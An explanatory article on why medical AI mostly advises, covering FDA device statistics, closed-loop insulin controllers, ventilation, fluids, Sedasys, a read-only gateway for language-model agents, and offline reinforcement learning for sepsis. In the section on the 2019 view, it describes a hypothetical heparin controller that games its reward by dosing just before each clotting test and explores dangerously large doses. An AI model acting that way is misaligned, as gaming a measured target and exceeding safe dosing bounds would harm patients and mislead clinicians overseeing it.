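# Why medical AI mostly predicts and advises rather than controls treatment

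## What offline use means and how clinical AI is used now

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that takes in information about a patient, such as a scan, a heart tracing or blood results, and computes a suspected diagnosis, a risk score, a measurement or sometimes a dose. Most of the products the US regulator has authorised analyse medical images. Usually a doctor or nurse reads the output and decides what to do. Few systems change a patient's treatment directly.

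If clinical AI is confined to offline prediction and diagnosis, distrust is only one possible reason. People often say it is the cause, but it might have little to do with it. Developers might lack the data to build anything else, regulators might not allow it, or the models might not be good enough. The word "offline" also covers arrangements that differ a great deal in what happens when the software is wrong.

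### Four modes of use

In offline use, a model runs on data that the hospital has already collected, and a person reads the output and decides what to do. For example, a woman arrives at hospital short of breath and has a chest scan. Software marks a possible clot in an artery of her lung, and a radiologist checks the mark against the scan and writes a report. The software does not act on the patient directly, and the radiologist can dismiss the mark if it is wrong.

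After she moves to a ward, a model that runs on her pulse, temperature and blood results as they enter her record pages a nurse at two in the morning about possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, opens with a similar case, in which the patient has no fever and looks well, the alert is the third of the shift, and the clinician has seconds to decide whether to believe it. Real-time advice like this uses live data to alert or recommend, but leaves the action to a clinician, who has to check the advice quickly.

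A patient's blood sugar is unstable, so her team puts her on an automatic insulin controller. A sensor under her skin measures her glucose, a program computes a new insulin rate, a pump delivers it, and the cycle repeats. This is closed-loop control, in which the device makes each change without anyone's approval. Staff choose the target and can switch the device off, but they do not see each dose before it goes in, and nobody can remove the insulin afterward. The controller limits the damage from a bad dose by adjusting the rate after the next measurement, a few minutes later.

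An autonomous action is a single clinical act that software completes without a clinician's review, such as renewing a prescription or screening for diabetic eye disease. In the screening, a camera photographs a patient's retinas and software issues the result before she goes home. A mistake can last longer than one made by an insulin pump running overnight, because no second measurement follows in five minutes. If the software misses her eye disease, the error may stand until her next screening.

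The US billing codes for medical services also classify machine work as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, according to how much of the physician's work the machine does. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains that assistive software detects relevant data but leaves all the interpretation to the physician. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* considers a simple split between assistive and autonomous software too coarse. It places the eye-screening system IDx-DR at the highest level of automation, and says that risk also depends on who monitors for medical events, whether a back-up exists and where the software runs.

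The sepsis alert shows why "offline" is a loose word for what hospitals do. The model behind the alert is as live as the insulin controller. Both take in fresh measurements all night. They differ in what happens next, since one pages a nurse and the other moves a pump. "Advisory" would describe most clinical AI better than "offline" does. (Machine-learning researchers also use "offline" in an unrelated sense, for methods that learn a treatment policy from stored records without trying anything on a patient.)

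Not all clinical AI is purely advisory. Some scanners now use AI to reconstruct the image, reduce its noise or position the patient. The radiologist still reads the image and makes the decision, but the software has already affected how the image looks.

### Learned models and how to score them

Hospitals used decision software long before the current wave of AI, and much of it runs on rules that people wrote, such as "if the patient takes this drug, warn against that one". Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, note that such systems behave predictably and have had most of their impact on safe prescribing. A learned model instead gets its final rule from training on data. To build one for sepsis, developers collect the records of many past admissions and label each one "sepsis" or "no sepsis". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers,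 from a few in the simplest case to millions in a neural network. A training program repeatedly computes a risk for each past patient, compares it with the label and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error.

A learned model depends heavily on how its training data are labelled. Abdelqader and colleagues point out that developers can define sepsis by billing codes, surveillance criteria, doctors' notes or the treatment the patient received, and each definition yields a different model. Learned models are also harder to update than written rules. When a regulator withdraws a drug, a programmer can edit a written rule the same day, but there are no past data on the new practice for retraining a learned model.

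Three measures describe how often such a model is right. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which matters most to the nurse who is paged.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ward patients have sepsis, and that a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 patients who do not have sepsis. That makes 135 alerts, of which 40 are correct, for a positive predictive value of about 30%. Now let only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis and leave the model as it is. It finds 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms, and the positive predictive value drops to about 7%. In general:

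positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. So a respectable model can still produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare.

Developers can trade missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the score at which the alert fires. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals installed, had an area under the curve of 0.63 in an outside test at a large academic centre, according to Abdelqader and colleagues. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of about 33%) and still raised alerts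 on 18% of all hospitalisations.

False positives and false negatives rarely do equal harm. Challen and colleagues cite a comparison in which dermatologists over-diagnosed malignancy in pigmented skin lesions that were hard to classify. This made them appear less accurate but was safer, and training a model only for accuracy does not encourage the same caution.

The consequences of a false alarm also depend on how the software is used. With a positive predictive value of 30%, a nurse checks about three patients to find one with sepsis, which many wards would accept. A device that started treatment on the same signal would treat more than two patients without sepsis for every one who had it. This is a reason to keep the alert advisory, regardless of how clinicians feel about the software.

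### The view from 2019

Challen and colleagues wrote that autonomous systems were a "long way off practical implementation in medicine". They could imagine AI algorithms one day directly controlling insulin pumps, or ventilators in intensive care. They expected research to move from models that classify patients to models that recommend treatments, and then to systems that act and keep learning.

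They illustrated their worries about that last stage with a program that controls an infusion of heparin, a blood thinner whose effect doctors follow with a clotting test. If its developers reward it for good test results, it might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test, which produces a good reading without stable control. If it keeps experimenting to improve, it might try dangerously large doses. Challen and colleagues called these problems "merely theoretical" in medicine at the time.

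They thought the field was held back by poor understanding of how to measure benefit and ensure safety, and by ethical and medico-legal concerns. Some of these problems could add to distrust, but they are different from clinicians refusing to rely on a machine. Automatic insulin controllers are now an accepted treatment, so what they forecast has already happened, though how far those controllers count as AI depends on where their algorithms came from.

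### What the American register shows

The best public list of clinical AI is kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed the complete list as updated on 4 September 2026. It held 1,614 entries, with decisions dated from September 1995 to June 2026. The FDA authorised 18 of these devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

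Radiology panels reviewed 1,230 of the entries, or 76%. Cardiovascular devices came next with 154 and neurology with 73. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports that radiology's share fell from a peak of 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

A device's medical specialty does not show what the device does. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) sorted the 1,357 entries on the FDA list in January 2026 by main function. Two of the researchers independently classified all of these entries and 125 Australian ones, and agreed on 96% of the combined set.

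| Main function | Typical examples | FDA listings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images and signals | Finding lesions or fractures, reconstructing images | 780 | 57.5% |
| Decision support and prediction | Risk scores, stroke and rhythm alerts | 380 | 28.0% |
| Treatment planning and support | Radiotherapy plans, surgical navigation, dose calculators | 104 | 7.7% |
| Measurement and modelling | Heart measurements, wound size | 78 | 5.7% |
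| Workflow | Routing images, laboratory automation | 15 | 1.1% |

This evidence roughly supports the common claim that medical AI mostly predicts and advises. More than nine in ten of the listed products interpret, predict, measure or route information. The treatment row is small, and it includes both devices that help deliver treatment and software that drafts a radiotherapy plan for a specialist to check, so the share that acts on a patient without approval must be smaller than the row's total.

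Function is still only a proxy for autonomy, but researchers have graded some devices, including surgical robots, by autonomy directly. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots are Level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement, and 6% are Level 3, where the robot carries out tasks under a surgeon's supervision. *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* describes Level 2 as covering tasks such as drilling bone after the surgeon has set all the parameters. The FDA is also considering autonomy as a measure for devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Its August 2026 discussion paper, which is not policy, raises the possibility of grading these devices by clinical significance and level of autonomy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory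 Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The tilt towards images has explanations that do not involve trust. Lee and Youn list early digitisation, large sets of labelled scans, well-defined tasks and equipment makers who could add AI to machines they already sold. Alshahrani adds a regulatory explanation. About 96% of entries came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2018 the FDA authorised a new kind of software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery in the brain, and 85 later clearances used the same product code. A company with another scan alert can therefore cite dozens of precedents, while one with a new kind of treatment controller may have none. The pattern on the list could have arisen without distrust, although neither study tested these explanations against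 it.

### What the register leaves out

An entry on the list means that the device may be sold. It does not show that any hospital has bought or used it. New versions of a device get their own entries, so Alshahrani reduced the 1,614 entries to 1,195 distinct devices. The reviewing panel does not always show which specialty uses a device, since emergency doctors or neurologists may act on an alert that the FDA files under radiology.

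The FDA has cleared many AI devices, but few have been tested for benefit to patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports a study of 1,357 listed devices in which researchers could link only 34 to registered prospective trials. They found three devices that had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

The list has gaps at both ends of the scale of autonomy. The FDA's web page for the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, warns that it is not comprehensive, because staff find devices mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms. A treatment controller whose maker describes it as a set of equations could easily be missing. At the advisory end, much software is missing because US law doesn't count it as a device. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation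 of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the legal definition excludes administrative software and some decision support that gives a professional a recommendation along with the means to review its basis.

The same briefing found no sign, as of June 2026, that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device. Yet Abdelqader and colleagues judge that AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, are perhaps the most rapidly adopted clinical AI of the past two years. Such fast adoption is hard to reconcile with blanket distrust of medical AI, although a draft note that the doctor can correct requires much less trust than a dose chosen by AI.

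Abdelqader and colleagues write that hospitals rarely consult clinicians before buying AI tools, and sometimes build the tools so deeply into daily work that staff cannot opt out. Even an accurate count of the AI in use would therefore partly reflect what hospitals choose to buy, not just what doctors and nurses are willing to rely on.

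## Automatic control of treatment and the algorithms trusted with it

Insulin delivery is the best-known treatment that a machine adjusts by itself. *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025) describes automated systems as the standard of care for type 1 diabetes, in which the body no longer makes its own insulin, and counts six approved systems in clinical use. Most of these systems use control methods that predate the current wave of machine learning.

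### One turn of the loop

The sensor under the patient's skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells rather than in the blood, so its readings lag behind blood glucose, especially after meals and during exercise, when levels change quickly.

The device then estimates the patient's current state from these late and noisy readings. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that uses a Kalman filter for this. The filter compares each reading with the value that a model of the patient predicted, and uses the difference to update the model.

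Next, the controller compares the estimate with a target and computes an insulin rate, which the pump delivers under the skin. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work after about 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The sensor registers the change in the patient's glucose, and the cycle repeats, in most systems every 5 to 10 minutes.

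The main difficulty is the delay between an insulin dose and its effect. A controller that acts every five minutes makes another 12 to 24 decisions before a dose reaches its peak effect. If it used only the current glucose reading, it would keep giving insulin for a high value that earlier doses were already going to bring down.

Meals make the delay a bigger problem, because glucose from food can reach the blood faster than insulin from the pump can act. Current commercial systems are therefore "hybrid", meaning the user tells the device about each meal, usually with an estimate of its carbohydrate content, and takes a dose for it. Royston and colleagues report that up to half of adolescents skip or delay their mealtime doses.

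### Two ways to compute a dose

The Medtronic 780G pump uses a form of proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues (2020), in *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, call PID the most common controller in almost all industries. For insulin, the basic formula is:

insulin rate = basal rate + K_P × e(t) + K_I × ∫ e(t) dt + K_D × de(t)/dt

Here e(t) is the measured glucose minus the target, and the basal rate is the background insulin the patient always needs. The K_P term responds to how far glucose is from the target now. The K_I term adds up past errors, so it raises the rate further if glucose stays slightly high for hours. The K_D term responds to how fast glucose is changing, giving more insulin while it is rising and less while it is falling. Engineers choose the three constants. If K_P is 0.02 units an hour for each mg/dL (milligrams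 of glucose per decilitre of blood), the K_P term adds 1.2 units an hour when glucose is 60 mg/dL above target.

PID control reacts to errors that have already appeared. Model predictive control instead uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose under different doses, and picks the best plan. A simplified version solves this problem at every step:

minimise Σ (Gᵢ − target)² + λ Σ (uᵢ − basal)²

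subject to: Gᵢ follows the patient model, and 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ u_max

Gᵢ is the predicted glucose i steps ahead and uᵢ is the insulin planned for that step. The constant λ sets how strongly the controller avoids unusual doses, and u_max is the largest dose allowed. The lower limit is zero because a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

The controller delivers only the first dose in the plan. Five minutes later it takes a new reading, discards the rest of the old plan and calculates a new one. AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closed-Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* that this method puts safety limits inside the calculation instead of adding them as checks afterwards. The Omnipod 5 system, which uses this type of control, predicts glucose for the next 60 minutes each time.

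Prediction seems to improve automatic glucose control. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a randomised crossover study in which time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, was 74.4% with a personalised predictive controller and 63.7% with PID. Five hours after an unannounced meal, glucose averaged 181 mg/dL with the predictive controller and 220 mg/dL with PID. However, the predictions get worse when the model does not fit the patient.

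Neither method requires a model learned from data. Tandem's Control-IQ uses predictive control with preset values for the patient's basal rate and insulin sensitivity, and has no adaptive learning. Other systems adjust some of their settings to the user over time. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) counts adaptive algorithms as AI but excludes systems that only follow fixed rules. Under that definition, Control-IQ would probably not count as AI, though some of its competitors would. So the success of insulin controllers is good evidence that medicine accepts automation, but much weaker evidence that it accepts learned models.

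### An hour of wrong readings

Suppose a patient's glucose is at its target of 120 mg/dL, but her sensor reads 180 mg/dL for an hour. Using only the proportional term from the example above, the controller adds 0.1 units of insulin every five minutes, or 1.2 units in total. If one unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra insulin will eventually bring it down to about 60 mg/dL. Anything below 70 counts as low, and a severe low can cause seizures or loss of consciousness.

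None of these doses looks alarming by itself. They add up because all 12 depend on the same faulty sensor and the insulin from each is still active when the next goes in. Feedback normally corrects a bad dose at the next measurement, but here the next measurement is wrong too. As her true glucose starts to fall, the reading falls with it and the later doses shrink a little, but much of the insulin already given has yet to act. An integral term could also keep adding insulin after the sensor recovered.

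Errors in scan-reading software do not build up like this. A radiologist checks each mark, and if the software repeats a mistake, it usually does so on another patient's scan.

Nobody could check an insulin controller's decisions in the same way, because it makes one every five minutes, or 288 a day, including 96 during eight hours of sleep. Approving each one would be more work than managing the diabetes by hand.

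Doctors can practically approve each dose when doses are less frequent. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial by Ying and colleagues in which a machine-learning system recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Doctors adopted 98.9% of the recommendations, and time in range was 76.4%, against 73.6% when senior specialists chose the doses. A person also has time to step in with UpDoc, a language-model system that adjusts insulin over days. A device that adjusts doses every five minutes has to be checked before it reaches the patient.

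### What makes the controllers acceptable

Insulin controllers have one target, glucose, which a sensor measures every few minutes, and doctors broadly agree on its healthy range. Engineers can therefore define good control and test for it, which is much harder when a treatment has conflicting aims.

They also have a physiological model that developers can use to test a controller before any patient wears it. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated trial with 300 virtual patients. Its model has 13 differential equations for glucose and insulin and 26 adjustable parameters. The developers gave each virtual patient different parameter values, connected a simulated sensor and pump, and checked whether the controller stayed stable.

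Simulation lets developers test sensor faults and missed meals that would be dangerous to test in people, and compare the old and new treatments on the same virtual patient. Simulation is useful only if the virtual patients behave enough like real ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues, who include FDA staff, therefore want developers to check the code, compare predictions with real data and estimate how uncertainty in the inputs affects the results. Few other treatments have a patient model that has been tested this much.

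Dose limits and fallback modes deal with faults that testing does not prevent. The controllers that Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues tested cap insulin according to the patient's usual daily requirement, suspend delivery when they predict low glucose, and return to the background rate if the sensor or pump loses contact. Such interruptions are fairly common. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a trial with 36 adults in which the automated system was operational 90.2% of the time, leaving more than two hours a day without it.

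Automation also arrived in stages. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes an early roadmap that began with pumps that only stopped insulin when glucose was low, followed by pumps that acted on predictions and then by hybrid control. Starting there was relatively safe because a pump that can only withhold insulin cannot cause an overdose by itself.

Finally, closed-loop insulin systems have been tested in many trials. Royston and colleagues found that in randomised trials in adults, these systems raised time in range by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, or more than two hours a day, without a significant increase in low glucose. A later analysis of the Medtronic 780G in ordinary use covered over 100,000 people. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled 10 trials with 786 people and found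 that time in range rose by about 22 points.

Even so, many people who could benefit from a closed-loop system do not have one. Royston and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of people with type 1 diabetes in the UK use an insulin pump, and fewer still use a closed-loop system. Their main recommendation is better access, which suggests that poor access is a bigger obstacle than distrust.

Implantable defibrillators are another closed loop that doctors accept. They monitor the heart and deliver a shock, or a burst of rapid pacing, when the rhythm meets preset criteria. In MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients, researchers programmed some devices to wait longer before acting or to act only on faster rhythms. AbuBaha and colleagues report that the share of patients who had a first inappropriate treatment fell from 20% to about 4%. Deaths also fell in the group whose devices acted only at high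 heart rates. Much of the improvement came from stricter limits on when the device could act and did not require a better algorithm for detecting the rhythm.

### How the FDA treats closed-loop devices

The FDA held a public workshop in 2015 on devices that control treatment automatically. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) lists the concerns raised there. Staff might become complacent, lose their skills or lose track of what was happening to the patient. There were also concerns about the devices themselves, including unreliable sensors, poor handling of disturbances and a lack of transparency.

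The agency's guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, appeared in draft in 2021 and in final form in 2023. It covers most of the features that made insulin controllers acceptable. The agency recommends that makers account for sensor errors and delays, show that the controller works across the range of intended patients, and justify any patient model they use as evidence. They should also explain what the device does when something fails, how it enters and leaves automatic mode, and how they have tested it with the people who will operate it. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company that does not follow it will need another way to convince the reviewers.

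The FDA created a device category for insulin controllers when it authorised Control-IQ in 2019, so makers of these controllers now have a precedent to cite.

### Neural networks inside the loop

Researchers have started to put neural networks into insulin controllers. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia published a crossover trial of a "neural-net artificial pancreas" in 2024. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, 15 adults used the network and the university's predictive controller for 18 hours each, in hotel sessions.

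Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the predictive controller, a difference of about 15 minutes over 18 hours. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the controller. The network needed only a sixth of the computation. These results are encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to establish that the network is as good as the controller, and could easily have missed a rare dangerous dose.

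In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), Rodrigues and colleagues report a pilot of a related system called AIDANET. Six adults with type 1 diabetes spent a week on their usual care and a week on AIDANET while living their normal lives. The new network needed roughly a 300th of the storage of the previous version. Time in range was 67.7% without meal announcements and 70.5% when users gave a simplified mealtime dose. These figures are lower than those from the hotel sessions, but the participants ate as they liked, which made the test harder.

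The researchers also compared the network's small automatic doses with those of the original algorithm. The two differed by less than 0.0317 units for 99% of doses, and not at all when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. With a dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% would be about three doses a day. Whether that matters depends on how large those differences are and when they occur.

In both projects, the network imitates a controller that engineers had already designed. *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), the protocol for the 15-person trial, describes its network as an implementation of an established controller. Imitation is useful because a smaller program could run on the pump itself, as UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* explains. It also makes testing easier, because developers can feed the same readings to the network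 and the original controller and compare the doses.

But the trials provide little evidence about whether AI can work out a good treatment by itself, because the network learned to reproduce the older controller's dosing policy with less computation. A network that learned a new policy from patients' outcomes could not be checked against an existing controller. Imitation can also weaken a safeguard. A predictive controller calculates doses within explicit limits, but a network only approximates those doses and could exceed the limits, so it needs a separate check. AbuBaha and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for learned heart-rhythm controllers, in which a simpler supervisor blocks any action outside approved bounds.

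Researchers are already going beyond imitation by using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. A trial listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, adds a mealtime-dose component trained this way to AIDANET.

### A network that detects meals

Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues trained a network for a different task, detecting meals that the patient hadn't reported to the device. The training data came from 199 patients simulated over 14 days, with no insulin dose given for a third of the meals. The network takes 32 features from the past two hours of glucose and insulin data, such as how fast glucose is rising. It outputs the probability of a meal and one of five meal sizes.

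If the probability is above 0.86, an app recommends a dose. The system reduces the dose by 1% for every minute since the estimated start of the meal:

recommended dose = (1 − minutes since meal / 100) × grams of carbohydrate / grams covered by one unit

For a 30-gram meal that began 25 minutes ago, and a patient who needs one unit for every 10 grams, this gives 0.75 × 30 / 10 = 2.25 units.

Fifteen adults enrolled in a crossover trial, and the researchers analysed results from 13. The system detected 20 of 24 meals, after about 26 minutes on average, and reported four meals that had not happened. Compared with predictive control alone, it reduced the share of time that glucose was above 180 mg/dL in the four hours after a meal by 10.8 percentage points. Time in range rose by 9.1 points, but this could have been chance. The total rise in glucose after the meal, one of the trial's main outcomes,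 did not differ significantly.

In one of the false alarms, a participant ate carbohydrate to treat low glucose, and the network classified the resulting rise as a meal and recommended insulin. That insulin could push glucose back down as the patient recovers and start the cycle again. The participant's glucose did not fall dangerously this time, and the researchers plan to switch off meal detection after a user reports eating to treat low glucose.

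The meal detector also required participants to confirm each dose it recommended, and they or the researchers changed about half of the doses for correctly detected meals. The changes were small, averaging 0.35 units, and only one was a reduction. So the network gave real-time advice inside a device that otherwise controlled insulin automatically. The researchers say a larger trial without confirmation is needed.

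### Ventilation

Closed-loop control of breathing is older than closed-loop control of insulin. Von Platen and colleagues trace it to an iron lung that a team under Saxton automated in the 1950s to regulate the carbon dioxide in a patient's breath. They list 18 studies of carbon dioxide control between 1957 and 2004 and conclude that all the systems remained at the proof-of-concept stage.

Measurement was a large part of the problem. Carbon dioxide is easy to measure in exhaled breath, but in patients with diseased lungs that reading can differ considerably from the level in the blood. Some researchers instead used sensors inside blood vessels, but one responded so slowly that it limited the controller, and a similar problem made another system oscillate. Continuous sensors of this kind later disappeared from the market. Carbon dioxide was also an incomplete target, since reaching the right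 level may take pressures or volumes of air that injure the lungs.

Oxygen control for newborn babies has gone further, and von Platen and colleagues name three commercial systems. These use a sensor on the skin to adjust the oxygen in the air that the baby breathes. In studies that compared automatic with manual adjustment, the automatic system kept oxygen at its target for at least as long in every case. Automation has probably gone further here because oxygen has a convenient sensor and a single setting to adjust. Clinicians' distrust seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, since they accepted automation in premature babies first.

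### Fluids

Avital and colleagues reviewed ten systems that manage intravenous fluids, for example during surgery or after severe burns. Seven were fully closed-loop, one needed a clinician's approval and two only gave recommendations. The FDA had approved only those last two.

One of these, Acumen Assisted Fluid Management, began as a fully closed-loop system, but Edwards Lifesciences bought it and sold it as decision support. The other, Burn Navigator, recommends an hourly fluid rate for patients with major burns. Its developers built a closed-loop version for research and animal testing but did not sell it.

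Avital and colleagues note that an advisory system and an automatic one can use nearly the same controller, and may differ only in whether the software is connected to the sensor and the pump. They also write that regulators generally consider decision support safer and easier to approve. A company with a working controller can therefore still decide to sell advice. None of the ten systems used deep learning, so unease about neural networks cannot explain why these products did not control treatment automatically.

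Clinicians' understanding may still matter. Avital and colleagues think that simple physiological logic helps clinicians recognise a system's weaknesses, which makes the system safer and so easier to approve. They expect automatic fluid control to start in operating rooms, where an anaesthetist is always watching.

### Anaesthesia and the Sedasys system

Anaesthesia seems a promising place for closed-loop control, but it lacks a sensor as direct as a glucose sensor. Many experimental systems adjust propofol, a fast-acting sedative, according to the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from the brain's electrical activity. In trials, these systems have generally kept the index in its target range at least as well as anaesthetists adjusting the drug by hand. However, the index measures unconsciousness only indirectly and does not directly measure pain, and muscle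 activity and some other drugs can distort it.

GE HealthCare's End-tidal Control, which the FDA approved in 2022, has a simpler task. It adjusts the delivery of anaesthetic gas to keep the concentration in the patient's breath at the level the anaesthetist chooses. The anaesthetist still judges how deeply the patient needs to be asleep.

Johnson & Johnson developed Sedasys so that teams without an anaesthetist at the bedside could sedate healthy adults with propofol for colonoscopies and similar examinations. A clinician set the dose. The machine monitored the patient's oxygen and breathing, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handpiece. If it detected signs of too much sedation, it reduced or stopped the drug. It was therefore only a partial closed loop, and its automatic changes were mostly in the safer direction.

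An FDA advisory panel supported Sedasys in 2009, but the agency rejected it in 2010. After an appeal, the FDA approved it in 2013 for minimal to moderate sedation, on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Johnson & Johnson started selling it in 2014 and withdrew it in 2016 after poor sales.

The failure of Sedasys is poor evidence that patients or doctors distrusted the algorithm, because the product also had limited uses and weak economics. Many American endoscopists preferred deeper sedation than it could provide, and the requirement for an anaesthesia professional nearby reduced the savings. The failure is often attributed to professional resistance because anaesthetists' organisations had opposed the machine.

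### Language models that can read devices but not operate them

Some engineers now want to connect hospital equipment to language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to call other software. In *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, Gerlach and Fischer (2026) built a gateway that lets an agent read measurements and alarms from a ventilator or patient monitor but not change any settings. The agent can propose a change, such as setting the oxygen to 45%, and the gateway checks whether the value is within the allowed range and whether the device data are current.

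The gateway records a valid proposal as a dry run and sends no command to the device, even if a clinician approves the proposal. Gerlach and Fischer tested this with simulated devices. Their guarantee assumes nobody has tampered with the software or the computer it runs on, and it does not cover bad advice. A clinician could still read the agent's mistaken proposal and change the ventilator by hand.

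## Learning treatment policies from patient records

Engineers can design an insulin controller because they know what good control looks like and have a tested model of how the body responds. Doctors lack both kinds of knowledge for sepsis. They agree that many patients need intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels), but disagree about how much of each to give and when. Researchers have tried to learn a treatment policy from the hospital records of many thousands of patients whom doctors treated in different ways.

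### Why a good prediction is not enough

Suppose a model correctly estimates a patient's risk of death at 40%. Her doctor still doesn't know whether to raise the vasopressor dose, because the estimate is based on what happened to similar patients under usual care. To choose a dose, the doctor needs to know what would happen to this patient under each option.

Confusing the two can do harm, as an invented example with 200 patients shows.

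| Patients | Lower dose | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 8 of 80 died (10%) | 1 of 20 died (5%) |
| Very ill | 10 of 20 died (50%) | 32 of 80 died (40%) |
| All | 18 of 100 died (18%) | 33 of 100 died (33%) |

The higher dose is better for both groups, but the patients who received it died almost twice as often because doctors gave it mostly to the very ill. A model that predicts death from the dose alone would correctly associate the higher dose with more deaths. But if a device therefore gave everyone the lower dose, deaths would rise from 51 to 60, whereas giving everyone the higher dose would reduce them to 45.

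Severity is a confounder here, meaning it affects both the treatment and the outcome. Researchers can correct for severity if the records contain it, but not for anything unrecorded, such as how ill the patient looked. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points out that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do. Even then, the estimated treatment effect may hold only on average. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the effect of sepsis treatment on an individual patient's outcome as largely unknowable.

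### Sepsis as a series of decisions

Researchers usually model treatment as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of making one choice after another under uncertainty. Gottesman and colleagues did this with the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis.

The state is a summary of the patient's condition. The study combined 47 measurements over each four-hour period and grouped similar results into clusters, 750 in the main tests. The action is the treatment for the next four hours, one of 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses, with no dose counted as a level for each. The reward is a score for the result. It is zero until the last period on record, then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

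The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Many algorithms do this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and making the best choices from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected value of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. The algorithm starts with rough values and updates them repeatedly, so whether the patient survived or died at the end of each record gradually changes the values of the earlier doses.

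Software can learn a game by trying unusual moves, but trying unusual doses on patients would be dangerous. The algorithm here therefore learns only from stored records, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. The 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 possible combinations. The patients' stays averaged 13 periods, so the records contain roughly 250,000 decisions, or an average of about 13 per combination. But doctors favour a few treatments in any situation, so many combinations have almost no examples.

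The method also assumes that the state contains everything relevant from the patient's history. Gottesman and colleagues tested how much the choice of state matters by sorting patient data into 100 clusters several times, each time from a different random start. Although the algorithm and the patients stayed the same, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices.

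### Why untried treatments look good

Some of the policies Gottesman and colleagues obtained made little medical sense. One tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm gave aggressive treatment a low value. It had almost no data on what happens to them without treatment, and nothing prevented it from rating that option higher.

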